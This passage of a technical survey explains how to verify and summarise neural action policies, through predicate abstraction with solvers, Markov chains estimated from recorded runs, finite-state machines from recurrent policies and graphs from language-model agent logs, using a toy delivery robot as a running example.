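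All four of the robot's start states are travelling, so the search starts there. After Charge, x is still at most 4 and b is 5, so travelling is the only candidate. After Go, each of the two predicates can be true or false, so there are four candidates. The table gives one witness for each arrow that has any.

| Action | From travelling to | Ignoring the policy | With the policy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
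| Go | travelling | (0,2) | (0,2) |
| Go | stranded | (0,1) | none |
| Go | arrived, charge left | (4,2) | (4,2) |
| Go | arrived, battery empty | (4,1) | none |
| Charge | travelling | (0,1) | (0,1) |

No action applies after arrival, so the search is finished. The summary has two groups, "travelling" and "arrived", and three arrows. A search that ignores the policy reaches all four groups and finds six arrows, including one for charging after being stranded. The policy would also charge when stranded, so this arrow belongs to the full policy predicate abstraction, but the search that follows the policy never reaches it.

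The two-group graph proves that the robot is never stranded. It doesn't show when the robot charges, because both actions lead from travelling back to travelling. A reader needs another predicate to find that out.

### The 2021 and 2022 experiments

The 2021 study tested computation speed on Racetrack. The car moves on a map of 35 by 12 squares, and the policy chooses among nine accelerations from the car's position and velocity. Each of the four networks had two hidden layers, with 16, 24, 32 or 64 neurons per layer. Every computation had a limit of 12 hours and 4 GB of memory. To keep the model simple, Vinzent and Hoffmann checked for a crash only at the end of each move, so any summary would describe a car that can jump over a wall when it is moving fast.

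Vinzent and Hoffmann compared three versions of the program. One accepted every arrow that passed the relaxed test, which allows fractional values. The other two then checked those arrows exactly, one with branch and bound and the other with Z3. The relaxed version was the fastest, and its graph was nearly always the same size as the exact one. Among the settings with many start states, the sizes visibly differed in only one, the smallest network with 30 predicates. They suspect that the relaxed test works so well because the program combines it with an exact test of the environment's moves. The Z3 version was the slowest, and in one setting with 75 predicates it could not finish when there was more than one start state.

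The 2022 study added three problems and tested which start states the method can prove safe. Each problem had networks with two hidden layers of 16, 32 or 64 neurons, trained with rewards for reaching the goal and penalties for unsafe states. The limits were again 12 hours and 4 GB of memory.

| Problem | Unsafe if | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Racetrack | the car crashes | no start proved safe until every threshold was in |
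| Blocksworld, 6 and 8 blocks | too many blocks are on the table | every start proved safe once all thresholds except those on cost were in |
| 8-puzzle | one particular tile is in one particular position | 4,839 of 4,900 abstract starts proved safe |
| Transport | the truck crosses the bridge with more than one package | an unsafe run of one step for the networks with 16 and 32 neurons per layer |

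The Transport result came from a competing method, bounded model checking, which encodes a whole run of fixed length in one solver query, with a copy of the network for every step. It is good at finding short unsafe runs, and it found a three-step one for each Racetrack policy. But the queries soon become too large. On Blocksworld it never got beyond six steps, and on Transport it took 20,548 seconds to find the one-step run for the network with 32 neurons per layer. Policy predicate abstraction tests one arrow at a time, so it needs only one copy of the network at a time, an advantage that Vinzent, Sharma and Hoffmann point out in *Neural Policy Safety Verification via Predicate Abstraction* (2023).

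The other competing method ran the policy from every start state and listed the states it reached. It took less than a second per policy on Racetrack but ran out of memory on all the other problems. Racetrack is therefore poor evidence for abstraction. Blocksworld is better evidence, because its problems were too large for their reachable states to be listed.

### Why a coarser graph can take longer

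A graph with fewer groups needs fewer tests, but it does not necessarily take less time to compute. In both studies, each test took longer when the groups were large, because the solver had to reason about the network over a wider range of inputs.

The robot's single neuron shows why. If b can be anything from 0 to 5, then b − 1 lies between −1 and 4, and the solver has to consider both cases of the ReLU. Suppose we split the states by whether b ≥ 2. In the group where it holds, b − 1 is positive, so h = b − 1. In the other group, b − 1 is at most 0, so h = 0. There are now two groups instead of one, but the network is a linear formula within each. In a network with 128 hidden neurons, narrowing a group can settle which ReLU case applies for many neurons at once.

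On Racetrack in 2021, the computing time rose and fell with the number of groups only when there were many predicates. With few predicates, the time per test mattered more. In 2022 this effect was strongest on Transport, where computing with small sets of predicates took extremely long.

The number of groups doesn't grow steadily with the number of predicates either. In the 2021 experiments it first rose and then fell. We can reproduce this with the robot by allowing only one start state, (0,5), distinguishing all six positions from the beginning, and then adding battery thresholds one at a time.

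| Thresholds on the battery | Groups reached |
| --- | --- |
| none | 6 |
| b ≥ 3 | 11 |
| b ≥ 2 and b ≥ 3 | 15 |
| b ≥ 2, b ≥ 3 and b ≥ 4 | 18 |
| b ≥ 2, b ≥ 3, b ≥ 4 and b ≥ 5 | 7 |

The real run from (0,5) has seven states. With only the threshold b ≥ 3, the start group also contains (0,3), from which the robot would reach (1,2), so the search must follow that false lead too. Each new threshold creates more groups that false leads can reach. The last threshold separates b = 4 from b = 5, which narrows the battery level enough to eliminate all the false leads at once and leave only the real run.

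Including the network can save time overall. On Racetrack and Blocksworld, with a small or moderate number of predicates, the policy's graph took longer to compute than the graph of everything the environment allows. With many predicates it was quicker, because the policy reaches so few groups that the time saved exceeds the time spent on network tests. Vinzent, Steinmetz and Hoffmann add that this depends on their networks being small.

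### What this means for a tool that opens with a coarse view

Under the 2021 proposal, users would see a small summary first. That summary may take the most computation, so users could wait longest for the first view. The next view might come faster, or it might fall in the range where the graph is largest. Neither study measured how long a person would wait between views.

The tool could instead compute a fine graph in advance and merge its groups for display. This is safe because the fine graph contains every move the policy can make from its start states, and merging doesn't remove any. It can also give a better graph than computing the coarse one directly. The robot's five-group graph uses the predicates b ≥ 2, x + b ≥ 6 and x ≥ 1. Merging the two groups that differ only in x ≥ 1 gives four groups and five arrows, one arrow fewer than the graph computed directly from the first two predicates.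 The merged graph still shows that the robot charges at most once.

The fine graph is hard to choose. If it includes every threshold, it may be too large to compute, as it was for explicit listing on three of the four problems. On Blocksworld the best choice was the set that left out only costs, but the researchers had to know the problem to guess that. If there are few enough states to list, as on Racetrack, the tool can list them and group them by any predicates the user chooses.

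The tool could also show an unfinished graph. The tests without the network are quick, so it could first draw every arrow that the environment allows and then delete those that the solver rules out. The robot's owner would first see four groups and six arrows, and a little later two groups and three arrows. Every version includes all the real behaviour, so a missing arrow never appears later. The tool would need to mark which arrows the solver has confirmed, because the others may still disappear.

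### Policies that choose only among applicable actions

In the studies so far, a policy could pick an action that isn't applicable, which ended the run. This can make a useless policy look safe. Suppose the robot's network is badly trained and also picks Charge when b = 5. A robot that starts with a full battery then stops immediately, and the others stop as soon as they have recharged. None of them arrives, but none is stranded, so the policy counts as safe. The graph with the groups "travelling" and "arrived" doesn't reveal the problem, because it is identical to the graph of the good policy. It still has an arrow to "arrived", with (4,2) as a witness.

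Programmers often prevent such stalling with applicability filtering, which makes the policy pick the applicable action with the largest output. The verification method could not handle this filtering until Vinzent and Hoffmann (2024), in *Neural Action Policy Safety Verification*, added it to the solver's constraints. Before, the chosen action's output had to be larger than that of every other action. Now it only has to be larger than those of the other applicable actions. With the filter, the badly trained robot would go when b = 5 and follow the same four runs as the good one.

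The words "or it is not applicable" make the constraints much harder to solve. An action is inapplicable only if the guards of all its operators fail, and each guard can fail in several ways. If an action has eight operators with three conditions each, there are 3^8 = 6,561 combinations of failures. Vinzent and Hoffmann avoid listing them by writing a separate constraint for each operator, which gives eight constraints with four alternatives each. They also drop any condition that the source group already settles. For one policy on a Blocksworld problem with four blocks, these changes reduced the time from 8,550 seconds to 17, compared with 5 seconds without the filter. These times include an automatic search for predicates. The improved program produced a result for 18 of 27 policies, and the unimproved version for seven.

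The 8-puzzle policy with 32 neurons per layer that ignores costs was safe without the filter and unsafe with it, so its earlier safety was due to stalling. Jain, Cascioli and colleagues, in *Safety Verification of Tree-Ensemble Policies via Predicate Abstraction* (2024), also note that the 8-puzzle and Transport policies from the 2022 study never reach their goals. The figure of 4,839 safe starts is therefore correct but doesn't mean that the policy solves the puzzle from any of them. A policy summary should include a predicate for the goal and mark the states where a run can stop early.

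### Other policies and the current limits

The method doesn't depend on neural networks. Jain and colleagues also applied it to tree ensembles, policies that add up the outputs of many small decision trees, by replacing Marabou with Veritas, a solver made for such trees. The ensembles had learned to imitate neural policies, usually performed about as well, and were often orders of magnitude faster to verify. Jain and colleagues also used the method on a simulated Turtlebot, a small wheeled robot with continuous sensor readings, without changing the definition of the graph.

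Neural policies are still hard to analyse this way. In *Formula Neural Networks as Action Policies in Safety-Critical Planning* (2026), Putrich, Bauerschmidt and colleagues gave the program 24 hours and 16 GB for each of 26 neural policies, and it reached a verdict on only five. They also trained networks whose hidden neurons compute logical formulas, again by imitation. When these were trained in one particular way, the program reached a verdict on 16, and in one case the time fell from 22,528 seconds to 43. As in the 2024 experiments, the program also had to find its own predicates, so computing a single graph with given predicates may take less time.

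Such imitations could suit someone who hasn't yet chosen a policy. They don't help a reader who wants to understand a network already in use, because the imitation can behave differently. For example, one group of tree ensembles for the Turtlebot avoided a wall by turning on the last step, while the neural policy they had learned from drove into the wall. Running the neural policies was often more informative than using the solver. Putrich and colleagues found unsafe runs by sampling in 18 of the 21 cases where verification ran out of time.

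## Estimating the summary from recorded runs

To compute a policy predicate abstraction, a program needs the network's weights and a model of the environment. People who use a policy often have neither, for example when a company offers it only as an online service. They can still run the policy, record every state and action, sort the states into groups and count how often a run moves from one group to another. Sequeira and Gervasio (2020), in *Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, estimate the probability that action a leads from state s to state s′ as n(s, a, s′) / n(s, a), the number of times a led from s to s′ divided by the number of times the agent chose a in s. The same formula works for groups of states.

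### The robot's estimated chain

The robot's four runs contain 24 steps. With the groups "travelling" and "arrived", 20 steps stay in travelling and 4 lead to arrived. In the resulting Markov chain, the robot has a 4/24, or 1/6, chance of arriving at each step.

A chain with a constant 1/6 chance of arriving at each step correctly predicts an average of six steps, but it gets the distribution wrong. It predicts that one run in six arrives after the first step, which never happens because the corridor alone takes five moves, and that a third of runs are still travelling after six steps, when every real run has arrived. Its predictions about charging are also right only on average. Of the 24 steps, 4 are Charge and 4 are arrivals, so the chain predicts an average of one charge per run, but it also predicts that half the runs never charge and a quarter charge twice or more.

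These errors come from the Markov assumption that the next group depends only on the current one. Robots at x = 0 and x = 4 are both "travelling", but only the one at x = 4 can arrive on the next step. The chance of 1/6 is right for a step picked at random from the recordings, but the true chance for any particular state is either 0 or 1. More data of the same kind would not help, since repeating the four runs a thousand times would give 1/6 again.

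### Splitting groups by expected reward

Better groups do help, and Topin and Veloso, in *Generation of Policy-Level Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, give an algorithm for finding them. It needs recorded transitions, a list of yes-or-no features, and a policy that it can query. It also needs a value function, which estimates the total future reward from each state. Many training methods produce one along with the policy. The algorithm works as follows:

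1. Discard every transition in which the current policy would have chosen a different action. (The recordings may date from training, when the policy was still changing.)
2. Put the remaining states into one group per action.
3. For each group and feature, calculate how much the expected reward depends on the feature.
4. Find the group and feature with the highest result, and split that group on that feature. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until no result exceeds a threshold ε.
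5. For each group, work out what share of its transitions leads to each group. These shares are the probabilities on the arrows.

The quantity in step 3 is called the importance of feature f in group c:

I = (q₀ − q₁) √(p₀ p₁)

Here q₀ and q₁ are the average values of the states in which the feature is false and true, and p₀ and p₁ are the shares of such states in the group. The algorithm ignores the sign. A feature is important if it makes a large difference to the expected reward and divides the group fairly evenly.

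We can run the algorithm by hand for the robot. Let each step have a reward of −1, so that a state's value is minus the number of steps left, and let the features be b ≥ 2, x ≥ 1 and x + b ≥ 6. Set ε to 1, as Topin and Veloso did in their tests. The recordings contain 20 states where the robot goes and 4 where it charges. The feature x + b ≥ 6 holds in half of the Go states, which have 2 steps left on average, while the other half have 5. Its importance is therefore 3 × 0.5 = 1.5, compared with 1.25 for x ≥ 1 and 0 for b ≥ 2, which is true in all 20 states. The algorithm splits the Go group on x + b ≥ 6. After that, every importance is at most 0.82, which is below ε, so it stops.

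The result is a chain of three groups and an end node. From "going with a charge still ahead", the robot has a 60% chance of staying in that group and a 40% chance of moving to "charging". After charging, it always moves to "going after the last charge", where it has a 60% chance of staying and a 40% chance of arriving. The chain shows that the robot charges exactly once. The timing is still wrong, because the chain allows a run to arrive after three steps.

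The table compares this chain with three others from the same recordings. All four correctly predict an average of six steps.

| How the states before arrival are grouped | Groups | Earliest possible arrival | Runs predicted to arrive too early |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All together | 1 | step 1 | 60% |
| By the algorithm | 3 | step 3 | 52% |
| By position | 5 | step 5 | 41% |
| By position and by x + b ≥ 6 | 9 | step 6 | none |

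The chain with nine groups is exact. Every run takes six steps, and the robot is equally likely to charge at each position from 1 to 4.

Topin and Veloso chose expected reward as their measure because it is usually available and because states with similar values probably have similar futures. There are exceptions, such as (1,5) and (2,2). The robot has four steps left in both states, but it will charge again only from (2,2). The algorithm separated them because x + b ≥ 6 also happened to predict the number of steps left. It would have ignored a feature that changed the robot's route without changing the reward. Topin and Veloso say users can substitute another measure.

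Another drawback of using recordings from training is that step 1 removes actions the current policy would not choose but keeps states it would never reach. Suppose the recordings contain each of the 25 travelling states once. The chance of arriving is then 4/25, and the predicted average is 6.25 steps instead of 6. Sequeira and Gervasio let the user decide which part of an agent's history to count.

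The graphs stay small in Topin and Veloso's test problem, in which an agent has to make an item from other items it must make first. They varied the problem from 32 states to over a billion, and the number of groups grew more slowly than the number of items. Predictions of the agent's actions were consistently correct when the outcomes of actions were certain, and became gradually less accurate over longer horizons when the outcomes involved chance.

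### Clusters first, words afterwards

Topin and Veloso's nodes have no description in ordinary language. McCalmone, Le and colleagues (2022) designed the graphs in *CAPS* for people who know nothing about reinforcement learning. Their program records fewer than 500 steps. For each step, it stores the state, action, next state, expected reward and a measure of how uncertain the policy's choice of action was.

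It then groups the records with a clustering algorithm called CLTree, which scatters artificial points evenly among the real ones and trains a decision tree to tell the two apart. The tree divides the space by thresholds, and the regions where real points are dense become the groups. The further from its root we cut the tree off, the more groups we get and the narrower they are, so the user can set the size of the graph by choosing the height of the tree.

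Users who don't want to choose can let the program find the height with the lowest total of three terms:

- the average squared difference between each group's expected reward and the reward that the chain implies for it
- the average entropy of the actions in each group, which is zero if the policy does the same thing throughout the group
- the number of groups multiplied by a penalty α

The robot's travelling group contains 20 Go steps and 4 Charge steps, so its entropy is 0.65 bits. Splitting it at b ≥ 2 reduces the entropy to zero and adds one group. On these two terms alone, the split is worthwhile if α is less than 0.65.

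CAPS describes the groups in words only after forming them. The user supplies predicates, such as "moving right slowly", and a group's label includes each predicate that holds in more than a certain share of the group's recorded states. Hayes and Shah's 2017 system required a predicate to hold in every state in the group. In one comparison on Cartpole, a task in which a moving cart balances a pole, that stricter rule left a group with no description. CAPS puts "or" between predicates that exclude each other. It puts "and" between other pairs if they are strongly correlated, and "or" if they are not.

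Since the groups don't depend on the predicates, a poor choice of predicates can't change the arrows. But a label may be false for some of the states it describes. For example, in 20 of the robot's 24 recorded travelling states (83%), the battery is at least 2. With a required share of 80%, the label for travelling would include "good battery". The four exceptions are exactly the states in which the robot charges, so the label would hide the reason for charging. Labels in a policy predicate abstraction can't be false in this way, because the predicates define the groups.

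CAPS also highlights the nodes where the policy most strongly favours one action, on the assumption that the right action matters most there. In Mountain Car, where a weak car has to rock back and forth to get out of a valley, it highlights the moment when the car is high on the left slope and stops accelerating. A later version by Liu, McCalmon and colleagues (2023), *A novel policy-graph approach with natural language and counterfactual abstractions*, labels the nodes with the time the agent needs to reach the goal from there and the probability that it fails.

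### Groups defined by hand-chosen predicates

Other work forms the groups from predicates, as policy predicate abstraction does, but estimates the arrows from recorded runs. *Explaining the Behaviour of Reinforcement Learning Agents in a Multi-Agent Cooperative Environment* (Domènech i Vila, Gnatyshak and colleagues, 2024) defines such a policy graph formally. Each node v stores its predicates and its probability. Each arrow stores P(v′, a | v), the probability that the agent in v chooses action a and ends up in v′. The probabilities on the arrows leaving a node add up to 1. For the travelling robot, they are 2/3 for going and still travelling, 1/6 for charging and 1/6 for going and arriving.

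These numbers combine the policy's choices with the environment's response. To separate the two, we can first add up the numbers on the arrows for each action. The robot goes in 5/6 of travelling steps, and 1/5 of the steps in which it goes end in arrival.

Climent, Gnatyshak and Alvarez-Napagao, in *Applying and Verifying an Explainability Method Based on Policy Graphs* (2021), built policy graphs for Cartpole. They began with ten predicates, such as "pole falling left" and "cart near the middle", and recorded 2,000 runs for each trained network. Their program uses the graph to answer three kinds of question. It predicts what the agent will do in a state by looking up the most frequent action there. It explains when the agent performs an action by listing the nodes where that action is most likely. It explains why the agent did not perform an action by finding similar nodes where the action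 is more likely and reporting which predicates differ.

The recordings did not cover every combination of predicates. If a user asks about a missing combination, the program answers from the most similar node it has. That answer is a guess, so it would be sensible to mark it as one.

The ten predicates were inadequate. Climent and colleagues tried controlling the cart with the graph's most frequent action in each node, and the pole often fell or the cart left the track. They suspected that the network had learned to keep the pole tilted but stable, which no predicate described. They added "stuck left" and "stuck right", and the graph then balanced the pole about as often as the network did. This is a little puzzling, because their definitions count a pole as stuck only if its angular velocity is exactly zero, which should be rare. Still, controlling the cart with the graph revealed a fault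 that they could not have found by checking whether the graph's explanations sounded sensible.

The predicates needed depend on the task. Domènech i Vila and colleagues studied two agents that cook together in the game Overcooked-AI, and found that predicates about the partner were crucial for reproducing an agent's behaviour. *Explaining Autonomous Vehicles with Intention-aware Policy Graphs* (2025) adds scores for possible goals. For example, the goal of keeping to the lane scores 0.993 in a node where a car is travelling fast and facing forward, with objects ahead but no signs or pedestrians nearby.

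### Policies with a memory

All these methods group states of the environment. This is not enough for a recurrent policy, which carries a memory from one step to the next and may act differently in the same state depending on what happened earlier. The memory is a long list of numbers with no obvious meaning.

Koul, Fern and Greydanus (2018), in *Learning Finite State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks*, turn this memory into a small set of discrete states. Unlike the methods above, theirs needs access to the network's internals. They first run the policy and record its memory and the features it extracts from each image. They then train two small networks to compress these records into codes made of −1, 0 and 1, and to reconstruct the originals from the codes. They insert these networks into the policy so that all its memory and input must pass through the codes. If the policy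 then performs worse, they train it further to imitate the original policy. They run it again and list which code followed which. The result is a Moore machine, a finite-state machine in which each state has one action attached.

These machines begin large, but a standard algorithm can merge states that are interchangeable. For the video game Pong, it reduced one machine from 373 states to 3 without changing the score. In the smaller machine, each observation led to the same action whatever had come before, so the policy made no use of its memory. The machine for Bowling had only one observation symbol, so that policy was ignoring the screen and playing a fixed sequence of moves. Koul and colleagues note that this was not obvious from watching it play.

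The codes can lose rare but important situations. In Breakout, the player has to press a button to continue after clearing the first board, but the machine didn't press it and ran out of time. Its best score was 423, compared with 773 for the original policy, so the machine describes a worse player than the policy it was meant to explain.

Some of the same researchers later questioned the merging in *Re-understanding Finite-State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks* (Danesh, Koul and colleagues, 2020). They found the small machines very hard to interpret because the algorithm merges states whenever this preserves the machine's output, even if the situations look completely different to a person. In their minimised machine for Pong, four quite different screens lead into the same state.

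They therefore start from the large machine and simplify only how it is drawn. They replace each series of states that has no branches with a single arrow, marked with the length of the series. They also combine parallel arrows and unroll loops that a run goes through only once. This leaves the decision points, where the next state depends on what the policy observes. One Bowling machine had 630 states but only 5 decision points.

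In Pong, only one decision point remained, a choice between three loops. The screens that led to different loops were almost identical. The ball starts in a slightly different place in odd and even rounds, and the policy had learned a separate routine for each. To test whether this mattered, Danesh and colleagues removed branches one at a time, forced the machine to take the most frequent branch instead, and checked the score. In all seven Atari games, they could remove every decision point without losing any points. The games were deterministic, so a fixed sequence of moves was enough to play them.

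This result shows which decisions the policy needs, but the pruned machine no longer describes what the policy does. The original Pong policy does switch between routines. If we applied the same test to the robot, the charge in (4,1) would disappear, because the robot can reach its destination without charging there. A tool could show both graphs if it labelled the pruned one as a modified policy.

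The approach was less successful where chance plays a larger part. It reduced two simple control tasks, including Cartpole, to two meaningful decision points each, but a simulated lunar lander still had 184 or 230 after pruning, depending on the size of the codes. In versions of the Atari games with random elements, different runs passed through largely different states, so a summary had little to merge.

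### Logs of language-model agents

In 2026, several groups applied these methods to agents built on large language models. These agents work through a task by writing text, calling tools such as a search engine, and reading the results. Their logs are long and have no predefined list of variables, so the first problem is to decide what counts as a state.

Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues (2026), in *Automata from Agent Traces*, define the state in the simplest way, as the last thing that happened, such as a search or an edit. They arrange the recorded runs in a tree and merge all nodes reached by the same activity. Then they delete any transition that occurred only once, unless it is the only way out of its state. They built machines with between 7 and 43 states from twelve public collections of logs, taking under a second for each machine.

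For the robot, this method gives a start state, a "Go" state and a "Charge" state. After a Go, the robot goes again 60% of the time, charges 20% of the time and finishes 20% of the time. After a Charge, it always goes. We learn that the robot never charges twice in a row, but not that it charges because its battery is low, because the states describe only what it did and not the situation it was in.

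Merging makes the machine more general than the recordings, because it can combine the beginning of one run with the end of another. Cho and colleagues call this an over-approximation, but it covers the recorded runs, except for the deleted transitions, and not everything the agent might do. When they tested the machines for the eight main collections on runs they had set aside, the machines allowed at least 99.7% of the steps. The machines also rejected all random sequences and at least 99.9% of shuffled ones. They were less reliable when the researchers deleted one activity from a run, rejecting between 61% and 98% of the altered runs, depending on the collection.

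Cho and colleagues also measured how well the current state predicts the next activity. They report the remaining uncertainty in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty of a coin toss. Across five collections, it averaged 2.44 bits when the prediction used only how common each activity is, and 0.93 bits when it used the current state. These values are roughly equivalent to choosing among five and two equally likely options, respectively. The best method also used earlier steps and reached 0.73 bits, so those steps contain some useful information that the last activity does not.

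*Taxi* (2026) reports a weaker result with 29 types of behaviour. Knowing the current behaviour reduces the uncertainty about the next from about 4.2 to 3.3 bits, which is still as uncertain as a choice among ten equally likely options. Knowing the previous behaviour as well reduces it by at most another 0.02 bits. A graph like this can show an agent's habits, but it is of little use for predicting what the agent will do next.

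A good fit doesn't always mean that the graph is specific to one model. Cho and colleagues built a single graph from the logs of four language models on tau2-bench, a customer-service benchmark, and it allowed every step that all four took. They conclude that the tools and instructions shape the graph more than the model does. Someone who wants to understand one model should therefore look at how it differs from others. The drawings in *Taxi* make this easier by colouring the arrows that are at least 12 percentage points more likely for one agent than for the other three.

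Other groups use richer definitions of a state. *ATLAS* (Lopez-Miguel, Bartocci and colleagues, 2026) studies an agent that tests computer systems for security flaws. A language model reads 20 runs of a task, proposes categories for the actions and results, merges categories that mean the same, and labels each step. An algorithm called Alergia then merges steps only if what follows them is statistically similar, so two steps with the same label can remain separate. With enough runs, such an algorithm could distinguish the robot's moves before charging from those after, without anyone suggesting the condition x + b ≥ 6.

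*Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) describes a program called TraceToChain, which clusters steps with similar features and adds two end states, success and failure. The program tests the Markov assumption in two ways. It checks whether knowing the previous state as well as the current one improves predictions enough to justify a more complicated model, and it compares the predicted time to success with the actual time in runs it did not use to build the chain. On seven sets of controlled runs, the predicted and actual shares of runs that had succeeded by any given step differed by at most 5.3 percentage points. Real logs from two well-known benchmarks remain to be tested. The robot's two-group chain would fail the second test badly, because it predicts that 60% of runs have arrived by step five, when none have.

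The published drawings often omit details to stay readable. *Reproducible Social Structure Emerges From Free-Form Interaction Among LLM Agents* (2026) includes an action only if the agents performed it at least 20 times, and omits some kinds of arrow below 7.5% or 5%. These cutoffs are reasonable for showing typical behaviour, but they would remove rare actions first, including dangerous ones.

### Behaviour that the recordings miss

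Suppose we record the robot only when it starts with a full battery. It charges at x = 4 every time, so a graph grouped by position has no Charge arrow at x = 1, 2 or 3, even though the robot does charge at those positions when it starts with less charge. Recording more runs from a full battery would not reveal this, because they are all identical. The chain with two groups doesn't reveal it either. Each run from a full battery has five steps that stay in travelling and one that arrives, so the estimated probability of arriving on each step is again 1/6.

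If the recordings do include other starts, we can work out how many runs are enough. Cho and colleagues prove that N runs contain every possible transition with probability at least 1 − δ if

N ≥ (1 / p) ln(r / δ)

where r is the number of transitions in the complete graph and p is the probability that a run contains the rarest of them. Suppose nine deliveries in ten start with a full battery and the rest are divided equally among the other three starts. Charging at x = 1 then happens in one run in 30. The graph by position has nine arrows, so 156 runs are enough to find them all with 95% probability. With 20 runs, there would be an even chance of missing the charge at x = 1. For a programming agent with 51 transitions, the rarest of which appears in about one run in a hundred, Cho and colleagues calculate 693 runs.

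The formula assumes that the runs are independent and that the policy will face the same mix of starts in future. It also requires p, which we can't get from the recordings for a transition they don't contain. If nobody records a start with b = 2, p is zero and no number of runs is enough.

Some programs give unseen transitions a small probability. TraceToChain does this by adding 1 to every count, including the counts for success and failure, which for the robot are arriving and getting stranded. After four runs, the counts change from 20, 4 and 0 to 21, 5 and 1, where the last two numbers are arrivals and strandings. According to the adjusted chain, one robot in six eventually gets stranded. After 4,000 runs the figure falls to about one in 4,000, but it never reaches zero, even though the solver's graph proves that stranding is impossible.

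Anyone who has the weights, an environment model and recordings can combine the two methods. The solver determines which arrows belong in the graph, and the recordings show how often the policy uses them. For the robot, the combined graph would have no arrow to "stranded". If the recordings came only from a full battery, the graph would still show that charging at x = 1, 2 and 3 is possible, with a count of zero beside each of those arrows.

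## Reading the summary: edges, paths and what is absent

The smallest graph that proves the delivery robot safe has two groups, "travelling" and "arrived", and three arrows (or edges). Go leads from travelling either back to travelling or to arrived, and Charge leads from travelling back to travelling. The group "stranded" is absent, so the robot is never stranded. The graph is correct, but a reader could wrongly conclude from it that the robot may charge before it first moves, may charge twice on one delivery, and may never arrive. These mistakes come from reading more into the arrows than their definition allows.

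### One witness per arrow

An arrow means that at least one state in the group makes the move, but it doesn't show how many do. For example, of the 25 travelling states, 16 go and are still travelling afterwards, 5 charge, and 4 go and arrive, but the drawing would be the same if only one state made each move.

That state need not occur in any run. The solver looks for a witness anywhere in the group, and for the Charge arrow it might return (0,1). The robot charges there, but every permitted start has b ≥ 2 and no run comes back to x = 0, so no delivery includes this state. Other witnesses for the same arrow, such as (1,1), do occur in real runs. Some arrows have no reachable witness. For example, in the graph with b ≥ 2 and x + b ≥ 6, one arrow's only witnesses are (0,0) and (0,1). If a tool shows witnesses as examples of behaviour, it should mark those that no known run reaches.

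### Paths that no run follows

A path can be spurious even if every arrow on it has a reachable witness, because one step may end in a state where the next can't begin. For example, a reader can follow the Charge arrow twice in a row, but the first charge takes the robot from (1,1) to (1,5), a state where it doesn't charge.

In 2023, Vinzent and colleagues distinguished two causes of spurious paths. Either the environment doesn't allow the next step, or it does but the policy picks a different action. The robot's graph has spurious paths of both kinds.

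| False conclusion | A path that suggests it | Why no run follows the path |
| --- | --- | --- |
| It may charge first | Charge | Policy: it goes from every permitted start |
| It may charge twice | Go, Charge, Charge | Environment: a full battery can't be charged |
| It may charge twice | Go, Charge, Go, Charge | Policy: the battery is at 4, so it goes |
| It may never arrive | Go five times, still travelling | Environment: the fifth move ends at x = 5 |

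The environment alone rules out an endless run. A robot can make at most five moves and charge at most once before each, so any robot that keeps taking applicable actions arrives within ten steps. The graph doesn't show this because it doesn't record position.

The same caution applies to paths that lead to an unsafe group. The 2023 program, which adds predicates automatically, proved 14 of 27 policies safe and found real unsafe runs for six. One of the safe policies, for the 8-puzzle, took 72 rounds of refinement. Until the proof was complete, its graphs contained paths to unsafe states, all of them spurious.

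### What a missing arrow or group proves

If the search has reached a group and found no arrow for some move, no state in that group makes that move. This includes states that no run reaches, so the result doesn't depend on the start condition. For example, none of the 25 travelling states leads to stranding, not even (0,1), which is unreachable.

A missing arrow also stays missing when the graph becomes more detailed. Vinzent and colleagues prove that if no state in one group can move to another group, no state in any smaller group made from the first can move to any smaller group made from the second. *The Modal Logic of Abstraction Refinement* (2026) studies how refinement changes the truth of such statements, using one operator for "in all refinements" and another for "there is a refinement in which". "The robot is never stranded" is true in all refinements of the two-group graph, whereas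 "There is a path on which it charges twice" is true in the graph but false in some refinements.

A missing group is a weaker result because it depends on where runs begin. If the robot started at (2,0), "stranded" would have to appear in the graph. We also cannot conclude anything about the arrows of a missing group, because the search never examined it.

Both kinds of absence also depend on the environment model. Suppose the real corridor has a ramp, and climbing it uses two units of charge instead of one. The robot could then go from (0,2) to (1,0) and be stranded, even though the proof would still be valid for the flat corridor in the model.

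### May arrows and must arrows

Researchers who analyse programs call the arrows described so far "may" transitions. Godefroid, in *May/Must Abstraction-Based Software Model Checking*, defines them alongside a stricter kind:

- There is a may arrow from A to B if some state in A has a transition to a state in B.
- There is a must arrow from A to B if every state in A has a transition to a state in B.

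None of the three arrows in the robot's two-group graph is a must arrow. We can get one by keeping "arrived" as a single group and splitting the other 30 states by whether b ≥ 2. The low-battery group then includes the five stranded states.

| Action | From | To | States that make the move |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Go | good battery | good battery | 12 of 20 |
| Go | good battery | low battery | 4 of 20 |
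| Go | good battery | arrived | 4 of 20 |
| Charge | low battery | good battery | 10 of 10 |

No Charge arrow leaves the good-battery group, so the robot charges only when its battery is low. The must arrow adds that it charges whenever its battery is low. We could not conclude this from the may arrow alone. A policy that picked Go at b = 0, where Go is not applicable, would get stuck there and still have the same four may arrows. (If an action has several possible outcomes, a must arrow means only that every state can make the move, not that it will.)

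Godefroid explains that with may arrows alone, we can prove only statements about all runs, such as "the robot is never stranded". We can't prove that some run does a particular thing, or that a statement about all runs is false. Marzari and colleagues describe an exception for a single decision: if every output that the over-approximation allows is unsafe, the policy is at fault. With both kinds of arrow, a statement comes out as true, false or unknown, and both "true" and "false" are reliable.

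Godefroid reports that the richer graph takes no more computation to build for ordinary programs. For a neural policy, a program would have to use the solver to look for an exception, which is a state in the group where the network picks another action or the move ends elsewhere. If there is none, the arrow is a must arrow. Vinzent and colleagues draw only may arrows, so their experiments do not show how long these extra tests would take.

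Must arrows are rare when groups are large, because a single state that doesn't make the step rules the arrow out. *Expressiveness and Completeness in Abstraction* (2012) describes a more flexible version, which guarantees a step into one of several groups without fixing which. The robot's good-battery group has such an arrow, since all 20 of its states go to one of the three groups. Including this kind of arrow would reveal the problem with the badly trained robot, which picks Charge when its battery is already full and then stops. The two robots have the same may arrows, but the badly trained one has no guaranteed step from the good-battery group.

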